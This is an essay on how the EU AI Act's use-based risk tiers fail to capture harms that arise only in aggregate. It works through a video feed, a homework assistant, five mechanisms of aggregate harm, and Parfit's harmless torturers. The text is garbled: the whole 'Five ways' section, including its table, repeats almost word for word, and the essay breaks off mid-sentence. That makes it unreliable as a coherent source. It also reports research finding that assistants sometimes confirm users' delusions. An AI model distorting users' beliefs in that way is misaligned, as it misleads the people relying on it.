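# Why Use-Based AI Risk Tiers Miss Harms That Arise Only in Aggregate

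## What a use-based risk tier measures

A use-based risk tier is a category that a law assigns to an AI system according to the system's intended use and the harm that use could do. Higher tiers carry more duties. Software that ranks job applicants is in a high tier because one bad score can keep somebody from getting a job. A spam filter is in the lowest tier. The best-known example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026.

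Aggregate harm is large across a population or over time, although each interaction contributing to it is trivial or very rarely harmful. For example, if a video app kept a hundred million people up ten minutes later than they intended, together they would lose nearly 17 million hours of sleep a night. No single evening would do anyone much damage, and hardly any viewer would think to complain. Critics of use-based tiers argue that the tiers miss aggregate harm because they classify one use at a time. This is mostly true of the AI Act, with some important qualifications.

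### Feeds and assistants

Recommender systems come up often in this debate. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed. A typical one gathers a pool of candidate items, predicts how likely the user is to watch, click or share each of them, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring items first. Whatever the user does next becomes data for the following round. Each decision is tiny, such as whether to show one clip before another.

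A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI product that answers requests on almost any subject and has no single intended use. One person may ask the same assistant to fix a spreadsheet, explain a rash and draft a wedding speech. Feeds and assistants have little in common technically, but the popular ones both have great reach (how many people use a system, how often and for how long), and almost every individual use is low-stakes.

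### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act covers both. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page include "recommendations" among the outputs that make software an AI system, and they define general-purpose AI systems separately. Under the same article, risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

That definition doesn't rule out counting how many people are harmed. Suppose a fault hurts one user per million requests, and the system handles a billion requests a day. The probability of harm from a single request is negligible, but across the whole service it is practically certain that somebody gets hurt each day, and the expected number is a thousand. The Act doesn't specify which probability to use, so its definition of risk is not really what excludes scale.

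The EU AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and its instructions, advertising and technical documentation are the evidence of what it intends. A system's tier therefore depends on a description of the product's purpose that comes largely from the company selling it.

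The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, labels the Act's four tiers unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. Article 5 bans unacceptable practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The transparency duties in Article 50 include disclosing that a chatbot is a machine and labeling deepfakes. Systems in the bottom tier face almost no duties.

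Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which existing law already requires an outside check. The law firm Skadden, in its *AI Act Update* (2026), gives lifts, toys and vehicles as examples of such products. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process, govern their data, design for human oversight and show that the system complies before they sell it.

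One Annex III entry, under democratic processes, comes close to addressing the worry about feeds. It covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, but excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. A chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters would fall under this entry. As worded, the entry would not cover a feed that shifts votes as a by-product of maximizing watch time, even if it shifted a great many, because the feed isn't intended to influence votes.

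Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it, and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty in the 2026 amendments, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states refused and kept a simplified version. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out. That limit applies only to systems that Annex III already covers, so it does not bring in feeds, even though they profile everybody.

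The exemption also depends on how a tool affects a single decision. A tool that tilts each of ten million decisions very slightly would seem to have a decent claim to the exemption, provided it did no profiling.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the list of uses in Annex III. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI has applied since August 2026.

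### Whether small harms can add up to a ban

The two manipulation bans in Article 5 are the parts of the Act most likely to catch a harmful feed or chatbot regardless of its stated purpose. Point (a) covers AI that materially distorts behaviour using subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Point (b) covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if nobody intended the distortion, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

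Harm that builds up gradually in one person can count as significant. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe psychological harms as especially important because they "may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent". The Commission adds that timing is irrelevant as long as the harm is reasonably likely, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. Even short-lived, reversible effects can matter if they recur often. One of the Commission's examples is a children's game that uses AI to tailor unpredictable rewards to each player and so encourages compulsive play. The consequences it lists, which build up over many rounds, include lost sleep, worse eyesight, trouble concentrating and poor results at school.

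The European Commission counts scale as a factor in assessing harm, including whether the harm reaches a large number of people, and it asks enforcers to consider "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as direct ones. But it also writes that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". The most natural reading is that affecting many people can make a significant harm worse, but many trivial harms do not add up to a significant one. The condition on behaviour also sets a minimum. Material distortion means a substantially reduced ability to make an informed decision, and the Commission excludes "minor or negligible impacts", so a nudge too weak for anyone to notice would meet neither condition.

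This is not completely settled. Commission guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the text more broadly. Point (a) leaves some room for that because it mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". Point (b) mentions only "that person or another person", although the Commission adds groups when it restates the conditions. Under the current reading, though, ordinary engagement features face little risk of being prohibited. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, lists music recommendation among the cases unlikely to cause significant harm, along with companion apps that aim to make users more engaged but don't manipulate or deceive them.

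### A video feed and a homework question

Take a free video app whose feed ranks clips by how long it expects each user to watch. The company describes it as entertainment.

The feed is an AI system because it infers from data about the user which recommendations to produce. Ranking by expected watch time is not obviously one of the banned subliminal or deceptive techniques, and an evening of clips does not ordinarily cause significant harm. A version that affected children the way the Commission's example game does could be banned. The feed is not a safety component, and entertainment is not among the eight areas of Annex III. The Annex's voting entry doesn't apply because the company never offered the feed as a way to influence votes. A feed that only ranks other people's clips neither converses with users nor generates content, so the transparency duties don't require the company to disclose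 anything, though a business that posts a deepfake there must label it.

The feed is in the bottom tier. The European Parliament had proposed adding the feeds of the largest platforms to Annex III, but the final Act left them out, and the EU regulates them mainly through the Digital Services Act.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks an AI assistant why dividing by a half makes a number bigger. The assistant is a general-purpose AI system, and the Article 5 bans still apply to it. The European Commission expects chatbot providers to build in reasonable safeguards against manipulation before launch, but explaining fractions raises no such problem.

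Suppose an AI assistant explains a fraction incorrectly to a student. The Commission thinks a system that incidentally makes things up may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys the system for sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely. The Commission counts education as a sensitive context, so this exception doesn't fully cover an assistant that gets many homework questions. But one wrong explanation of a fraction is far from serious harm.

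Annex III's education heading covers systems for deciding who gets into a school, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education they should receive, or detecting cheating in tests. A homework assistant does none of these, which leaves Article 50. The provider must make sure the child knows the assistant is a machine, unless that is obvious, and must mark the generated text in a form that other software can detect. Providers with products on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The assistant is therefore in the transparency tier, one step above the feed. The Act has separate rules for the models underneath such products, which it regulates "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

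If a company sells the same homework assistant to a school of 300 pupils for grading exams, it becomes a high-risk system. The homework version stays in its lower tier, though millions of pupils may use it. The distinction makes some sense because a wrong grade can do a child real damage, which a wrong explanation usually can't. But the number of users doesn't affect either classification.

### Where the number of people does count

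The scale of a system's use can make a difference when the Commission revises the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission can add uses by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets two conditions. The new use must fall in one of the areas Annex III already names, and it must pose a risk at least equal to that of the systems already listed. To assess the second condition, the Commission must weigh eleven criteria. One is how far a system "has been used or is likely to be used". Another is the extent of the potential harm, including its "ability to affect multiple persons".

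Under the Act, scale can be a factor in whether a type of use goes on the list, but once the list exists, scale does not affect whether a given system is on it.

The first condition limits even this, because no Annex III area covers entertainment or general conversation, and only Parliament and the member states can add an area, by amendment. The nearest existing area is democratic processes, but a system qualifies only if its provider intends it for use there, which is the same obstacle as before. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives December 2027 as the date Article 7 starts to apply for Annex III, so the Commission probably cannot use the power before then, although the five-year grant of the power formally runs from August 2024.

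Reach became relevant in one other part of the Act in 2026. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, takes over supervision of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulation's stated reason is the services' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms", which comes close to describing aggregate harm. The transfer changes which authority supervises a feed but does not move the feed into a higher tier.

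The definitions in Article 3 also include a "widespread infringement", which harms the "collective interests of individuals" in several member states. The term covers only acts that already break EU law, so it excludes aggregate harm from lawful systems, such as a feed that leaves every user slightly worse off.

### Why legislators chose uses

One sensible reason for building the Act this way was proportionality, a general principle of EU law that rules should go no further than their aim requires. Most AI systems are harmless, and sorting them by use lets lawmakers leave those alone. Recital 26 commits the Act to rules that fit the "intensity and scope" of the risks, though the tiers depend mostly on intensity. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers presented it as a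 solution to over-regulation.

The Act also aimed for legal certainty, which Fry lists among its official objectives as a way to encourage investment. A company can read Annex III and have a fair idea where its product stands. This would be much harder if the rule depended on the product's eventual effect on society.

The EU AI Act follows European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer assesses a product such as a toy or a lift before selling it and then attaches a CE mark. Before launch, a provider knows what its system is for but not how many people will use it. This is a decent reason for leaving reach out of a pre-market test, but not for excluding it permanently, since a regulator can count users after launch, as the Digital Services Act requires.

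Legislators can also look beyond a system's intended purpose. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems not intended for this, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. But each of these images gravely harms a particular person, so the ban doesn't change how small harms are treated.

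Fry, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, raises a deeper objection that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties rather than risks, because nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. This seems true of many suspected aggregate harms. A company can test how often its hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified people, but it cannot calculate before launch the chance that its feed will leave a country's voters more hostile to each other after ten years. A definition of risk based on probability and severity gives a regulator little help in assessing that harm.

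## Five ways that small effects become large harms

A regulator could keep use-based tiers but adjust them for the number of uses. It would measure the harm from one use of a product, multiply by the number of uses, and move the product up a tier if the total was large. Whether this works depends on how the small effects build up. They can do so in at least five ways, and one product may involve several.

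| How the harm builds up | Example | Would a per-use test catch it, after multiplying by the number of uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure of one person | Traces of lead in every meal | No. It takes data on each person's history |
| Rare severe failure | One serious failure per million conversations | Yes, if the test is big enough to find the failure |
| Tiny shifts across many people | Everyone becomes very slightly more anxious | Yes, if anyone can measure so small a shift |
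| Shared error | A whole town gets the same wrong answer | No. It takes data on whether people's errors coincide |
| Interaction | Trading programs set each other off | No. It takes data on how people or systems affect each other |

### Repeated exposure of one person

Lead in food shows how small effects can accumulate. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, points out that small amounts of lead can slowly cause mental health problems even though nobody could notice the lead in any particular meal. This can happen even if no meal contains more lead than the one before, because some of the lead from earlier meals stays in the body.

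The harm depends on how much of each dose remains when the next one arrives. Suppose every session with an app adds one unit of some bad effect, such as tiredness, and the effect becomes serious at 50 units. If a fraction r of the accumulated effect wears off between sessions, the level after n sessions is (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r. For someone who uses the app daily, if half the effect wears off each day, the level never exceeds 2 units, however long they keep using it. If only 1% wears off each day, the level passes 50 on day 69 and reaches about 97 by the end of the year. A test of a single session would show one unit in both cases.

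Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions doesn't show whether anyone is seriously harmed. A total of 365 million sessions a year could mean a million people opening the app every day, or 365 million people trying it once. People who recover slowly are seriously harmed in the first case, but nobody is in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often each person used the app and to follow people long enough to see whether the effect wears off.

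AI assistants might do something similar to their users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, argues that bad influence compounds, because a person who acts on a distorted belief makes the next decision in circumstances that the distortion helped create. This seems plausible, but privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't observe it happening to anyone.

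The AI Act's manipulation bans can already cover some harm of this kind, because the European Commission accepts that harm to one person may accumulate until it is significant. A regulator would still need that person's history to prove the harm.

### Rare severe failures

At a billion conversations a day, one serious failure per million conversations comes to 1,000 failures a day. Each failure may gravely harm someone, even though the chance of one in any given conversation is small. The expected number of failures is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

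A failure that occurs once in a million conversations is hard to find before launch. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a developer would need to run about three million for a 95% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in use.

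They define the aggregate risk of n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the probability that one query triggers the bad behaviour. This is the chance of at least one failure, which is the right measure if the failure is, say, a working recipe for a chemical weapon. It's less useful for aggregate harm. At a billion queries a day, the chance of at least one failure is practically 100% whether the model fails once per million queries or once per ten million, but the first rate harms ten times as many people.

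To get around the shortage of tests, Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for so little data, but an error that size could mean 1,000 victims a day when the forecast was 100, and 90,000 queries is still far fewer than a billion.

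After launch, a provider can count the conversations that show a problem. Sharma and colleagues had an AI model rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. The model found a severe potential for what the researchers call reality distortion in 0.076% of them, for instance because the assistant had confirmed a user's delusion. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, this rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations daily.

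These conversations could distort somebody's beliefs, but not all of them do. The researchers found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people who act on bad advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot. However, the 76,000 conversations may involve fewer than 76,000 people. One person in a bad month could account for dozens of them, in which case the problem is partly repeated exposure.

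### Tiny shifts across many people

Sometimes there is no failure to find, because the product has almost no effect on any one person. The case for caring anyway comes from public health, particularly from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), he argued that the reasons one person gets ill and a neighbour doesn't may differ from the reasons a whole population has a high rate of illness. He also pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had a baby with Down's syndrome in only about 0.7 of every 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and so about half of the babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over, whose individual risk was around twenty times higher or more, had only 13% of the babies with Down's syndrome.

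The same reasoning applies to a small change in everyone. Suppose anxiety scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and people more than two standard deviations above the average need treatment. (A standard deviation measures the ordinary spread between people. For men's height it is roughly seven centimetres.) Then 2.28% of people are above the treatment threshold. Now suppose a popular product raises everyone's score by 0.03 standard deviations, which is like making every man two millimetres taller. The share above the threshold rises to 2.44%. In a population of 100 million, about 167,000 more people would need treatment without having noticed the change.

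The 0.03 shift is hypothetical, and the calculation makes some fairly strong assumptions. Scores have to be close to normally distributed around the line, everyone has to move by the same amount, and crossing the line has to matter, which is easy to overlook. All of the 167,000 were already within 0.03 standard deviations of needing treatment. If anxiety gets gradually worse as the score rises, with no sudden change at two standard deviations, these people are only slightly worse off, like everyone else, and the headcount exaggerates the harm. The headcount is fair if the line marks something real, such as the point at which a person can no longer work.

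The evidence on whether everyone in a population shifts together is mixed. Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, compared 52 populations in 32 countries and found that extreme cases were common where the average was high. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for alcohol intake, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for sodium intake. They concluded that whole distributions move up and down together, so a country's heavy drinkers are in some sense a product of how much everybody else drinks.

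Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, object that this evidence compares different countries rather than following one country over time. In Mississippi between 1990 and 2003, the upper end of the body mass index distribution stretched out while the lower end moved much less. Average body mass index and the obesity rate still had a correlation of 0.93, so a high correlation doesn't show that the whole curve has moved. This statistical point seems right to me, and it considerably weakens the inference from Rose and Day's numbers.

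## Five ways that small effects become large harms

A regulator could try to fix use-based tiers by measuring the harm from one use of a product, multiplying it by the number of uses, and moving the product up a tier if the total is large. Whether this works depends on how the small effects build up, which they can do in at least five ways. One product may involve several of them.

| How the harm builds up | Example | Would a per-use test catch it, after multiplying by the number of uses? |
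|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure of one person | Traces of lead in every meal | No. It takes data on each person's history |
| Rare severe failure | One serious failure per million conversations | Yes, if the test is big enough to find the failure |
| Tiny shifts across many people | Everyone becomes very slightly more anxious | Yes, if anyone can measure so small a shift |
| Shared error | A whole town gets the same wrong answer | No. It takes data on whether people's errors coincide |
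| Interaction | Trading programs set each other off | No. It takes data on how people or systems affect each other |

### Repeated exposure of one person

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, points out that small amounts of lead in food can slowly cause mental health problems, even though nobody could notice the lead in any particular meal. Even if every meal contains the same amount, lead builds up because some of it remains in the body from earlier meals.

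Whether small effects build into a large harm therefore depends on how much of each dose remains when the next one arrives. Suppose every session with an app adds one unit of some bad effect, such as tiredness, and the effect becomes serious at 50 units. If a fraction r of it wears off between sessions, the level after n sessions is (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r. If half the effect wears off each day, a daily user never gets past 2 units. If only 1% wears off each day, the user crosses 50 on day 69 and reaches about 97 by the end of the year. A test of a single session would measure one unit in both cases.

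Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions doesn't show whether anyone is seriously harmed. A total of 365 million sessions a year could mean a million people opening the app every day or 365 million people trying it once. Only the daily use would cause serious harm, and only to people who recover slowly. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often each person used the app and follow people long enough to see whether the effect wears off.

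AI assistants might do something similar to their users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, argue that bad influence compounds. A person who acts on a distorted belief makes their next decision in circumstances that the belief helped create. This seems plausible, but privacy restrictions limited the researchers to individual transcripts, so they couldn't observe it happening to anyone.

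The AI Act's bans on manipulation can already cover some harm of this kind, since the European Commission accepts that harm may accumulate in one person until it is significant. A regulator would still need the person's history to prove that the harm had accumulated.

### Rare severe failures

At a billion conversations a day, one serious failure per million conversations comes to 1,000 failures a day. Each failure may gravely harm someone, even though the chance of one in any given conversation is small. The expected number of failures is the sum of the individual probabilities, so this calculation holds even if the failures are related.

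A failure that occurs once in a million conversations is hard to find before launch. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a developer would need to run about three million for a 95% chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day.

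They define the aggregate risk of n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the probability that one query triggers the bad behaviour. This is the chance of at least one failure, which is the right measure if the failure is, say, a working recipe for a chemical weapon. It's less useful for aggregate harm. At a billion queries a day, the chance of at least one failure is almost 100% whether the model fails once per million queries or once per ten million, but the first rate harms ten times as many people.

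To get around the shortage of tests, Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for so little data, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 1,000 victims a day instead of 100, and a billion queries is far more than the 90,000 they forecast for.

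After launch, a provider can count potentially harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues had an AI model rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. The model found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of them, for instance because the assistant had confirmed a user's delusion. They calculate that, at this rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such conversations.

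These conversations could distort somebody's beliefs, but not all of them do. The researchers found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people who act on bad advice don't always tell the chatbot afterward. On the other hand, the 76,000 conversations may involve fewer than 76,000 people. One person could have dozens of them in a bad month, in which case the problem is partly repeated exposure.

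### Tiny shifts across many people

Sometimes there is no failure to find, because the product has almost no effect on any one person. Public health research offers a reason to care anyway. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued that the reasons one person gets ill and a neighbour doesn't may differ from the reasons a whole population has a high rate of illness. He also pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had a baby with Down's syndrome in only about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and so about half of those with Down's syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over, whose individual risk was at least 18 times higher, had only 13% of the babies with Down's syndrome.

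The same reasoning applies to a small change in everyone. Suppose that anxiety scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that people more than two standard deviations above the average need treatment. A standard deviation measures the ordinary spread between people, and for men's height it is roughly seven centimetres. About 2.28% of people are above the treatment line. Now suppose a popular product raises everyone's score by 0.03 standard deviations, which is like making every man two millimetres taller and is too small to notice in any one person. The share above the line rises to 2.44%. In a population of 100 million, that is about 167,000 more people who need treatment.

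The 0.03 is hypothetical, and the calculation makes the fairly strong assumptions that scores are close to normally distributed around the line, that everybody moves by the same amount, and that crossing the line matters. The 167,000 people who cross it were all within 0.03 standard deviations of it already. If anxiety gets gradually worse as the score rises, with no jump at two standard deviations, these people are only slightly worse off, like everyone else, and the headcount overstates the harm. The headcount is fair if the line marks something real, such as the point at which a person can no longer hold down a job.

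The evidence on whether everybody moves together is mixed. Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, compared 52 populations in 32 countries and found that extreme cases were more common where the average was higher. The correlation was 0.97 for alcohol intake, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for sodium intake. They concluded that each distribution moves up and down as a whole, so understanding a country's heavy drinkers requires looking at how much everybody else there drinks.

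Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, object that this evidence compares different countries instead of following one country over time. In Mississippi between 1990 and 2003, the distribution of body mass index became more lopsided, as the upper end stretched out much more than the lower end moved. Average body mass index and the obesity rate still had a correlation of 0.93, so a high correlation doesn't show that the whole curve has shifted, which considerably weakens Rose and Day's inference.

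The average effect of a feed or a chatbot doesn't determine its harm. Suppose one person in a hundred, picked at random, moves up by three standard deviations and nobody else moves. The average shift is still 0.03 standard deviations, but now about 820,000 more people per 100 million cross the line. If the average instead stays the same and the spread between people widens by 1.5%, about 164,000 more people per 100 million cross, and a study that measured only averages would find no effect.

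Even the average is hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the 5% significance level), an experiment needs about 17,000 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.03, which is easy for a large platform. But if that shift builds up evenly over a year of daily use, an experiment on a single day's use would need more than two billion people in each group. The test therefore has to cover months of use, so it mostly stops being a test of individual uses.

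Rose also saw that a cause becomes invisible once everybody is exposed to it. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Statistics can mislead even when there are plenty of non-smokers to compare. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, even though 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so smoking is a poor guide to which of them will, even though it accounts for most of the deaths.

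If nearly everyone in a country uses similar feeds, a researcher who compares its citizens with each other could miss an effect in the same way. It might be more useful to compare the country with another one, or with itself ten years earlier, but many other things would differ too.

### Shared error

Suppose 1,000 voters in a small town each ask a different adviser whether a ballot measure would raise their property tax, and each adviser independently gets such questions wrong 5% of the time. About 50 voters will get the wrong answer, give or take 7. The chance that 100 or more do is less than one in a billion.

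Now suppose all 1,000 ask the same AI assistant, which is also wrong 5% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. There is a 5% chance that everybody gets the wrong answer, and otherwise nobody does.

The expected number of misinformed voters is 50 either way, and an accuracy test would give the assistant and the advisers the same score of 95%. But harm often isn't proportional to the number of people who get it wrong, so the difference may not average out over many questions. When 50 people in a town are wrong, the other 950 can correct them, or at least outvote them, but when all 1,000 are wrong, nobody in town can spot the mistake.

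With real assistants, users' errors are partly correlated, because people phrase the question differently, the assistant words its answers differently each time, and some users check elsewhere. Suppose each of n people has a probability p of being wrong, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The standard deviation of the number of people who are wrong is then the square root of np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 1,000 people and a 5% error rate, this is about 7 when ρ is 0, 69 when ρ is 0.1, and 218 when ρ is 1. Even a modest correlation therefore makes it far more likely that many people will be wrong at once.

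A test that grades one answer at a time can't measure ρ. Researchers would have to compare the answers that many people get to the same question, both within and across products, because two different assistants might make the same mistakes.

One advantage of sharing an adviser is that the provider, once it discovers the error, can fix it for everyone at once. With separate advisers, someone would have to track down each of the 50 bad ones.

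### Interaction

In the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms from many different companies reacted to one another and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. Critch and Russell use it as an example of harm for which no one is primarily responsible. People later stepped in and reversed the damage. A safety test of any one of the algorithms alone would probably have shown little, because the crash came from how they responded to each other.

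People also prompt each other to act, though usually more slowly. Suppose everyone who hears a rumour passes it on to 0.9 new people on average. A rumour that starts with 1,000 people then reaches 1,000 + 900 + 810 and so on, or 10,000 in total. If a feed makes people slightly keener to share, raising the 0.9 to 0.95, the total doubles to 20,000. A per-user test would correctly find that sharing had gone up by about 6%, but a regulator who multiplied that by the number of users would wrongly expect the rumour to reach only about 6% more people. If the figure goes above 1, the rumour can keep growing until few people are left who haven't heard it.

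Interaction can also make effects disappear. An assistant that polishes one applicant's cover letter improves her chances of an interview. If it polishes everybody's, there are no more interviews than before. Someone who tested the assistant on a few applicants and multiplied the gain by millions of users would predict many extra interviews that don't happen.

In the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that risk-based AI regulation fails fundamentally, and that better risk models won't fix it, because it assumes that harms follow from their causes in a stable, predictable way. This criticism is fair for harms that arise from interaction, but it goes too far when applied to the whole approach. Better risk models would help with rare failures, whose number grows in proportion to use, and with tiny shifts, which can also add up predictably.

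### Whose interests, and how sudden

The five kinds of harm differ in what someone would need to measure. Two other distinctions in the literature sound similar but divide the harms differently.

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) sorts AI harms by whose interests suffer, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. If the system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everybody has, here the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Societal harm is more than the sum of harms to individuals because even people who never encounter the system share that interest.

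Smuha's categories of individual, collective and societal harm don't match the five kinds one to one. A tiny shift across many people looks like collective harm, because it's a sum. But if the shift is in how much voters trust elections, it may also damage democracy, which makes it societal. Repeated exposure can ruin one person's health and remain an individual harm. Individual harms in her scheme can also be severe, as discrimination often is, whereas aggregate harm comes from interactions that are trivial or very rarely harmful. But she says societal harm typically arises from a widespread or repeated practice and not from a single act, so it often overlaps with aggregate harm.

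People don't challenge a practice when the harm to each of them is too small to justify the cost, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. If a company unlawfully costs ten million people two euros each, and a lawsuit costs five thousand, nobody sues, even though the total damage is twenty million euros. So aggregate harm can persist even where the law already forbids it.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. In the decisive version, a single superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly. In the accumulative version, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a healthier world could have absorbed causes a collapse. In her example,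 set in 2040 after years of disinformation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment, a cyberattack on power grids on three continents leads to economic collapse and war.

Of the five kinds, Kasirzadeh's accumulative path relies most on interaction. She describes AI systems building on each other's mistaken outputs, and feedback loops that amplify disturbances. But most of her "smaller" disruptions are enormous compared with the effects of a video feed. In her 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Aggregate harm also doesn't have to end in collapse. If an app made its users lose a combined 17 million hours of sleep a night, that loss would be worth preventing even if it led to nothing worse.

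Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects well enough for the idea to be useful. She replies that the complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that watch for critical thresholds and early warning signs. She grants that such systems need a lot of development and that the hypothesis needs further validation, for instance through simulations. Her reply is a decent reason to do the research, but it doesn't tell us much about how likely the collapse is.

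The academic literature on large-scale AI risks tends to support her view. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), which Kasirzadeh co-authored, reviews 86 papers and concludes that these risks are usually cumulative rather than sudden. However, the review was meant only to record how researchers describe the risks, and it did not assess whether any of them were plausible.

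## Whether effects too small to notice can count as harm

A legal test for significant harm to a person, like the one in the AI Act's manipulation bans, counts trivial effects as zero. If the test is applied to one use at a time, it can miss large harms made up of many trivial effects. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether morality allows us to ignore such small effects.

### The harmless torturers

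In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims, who all start the day in mild pain. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn but ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

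Parfit wants to refute the view that an act can't be wrong because of effects that nobody could notice. He sets out the core of his argument using a case about thirsty men, but it works equally well for the torturers. These four claims can't all be true:

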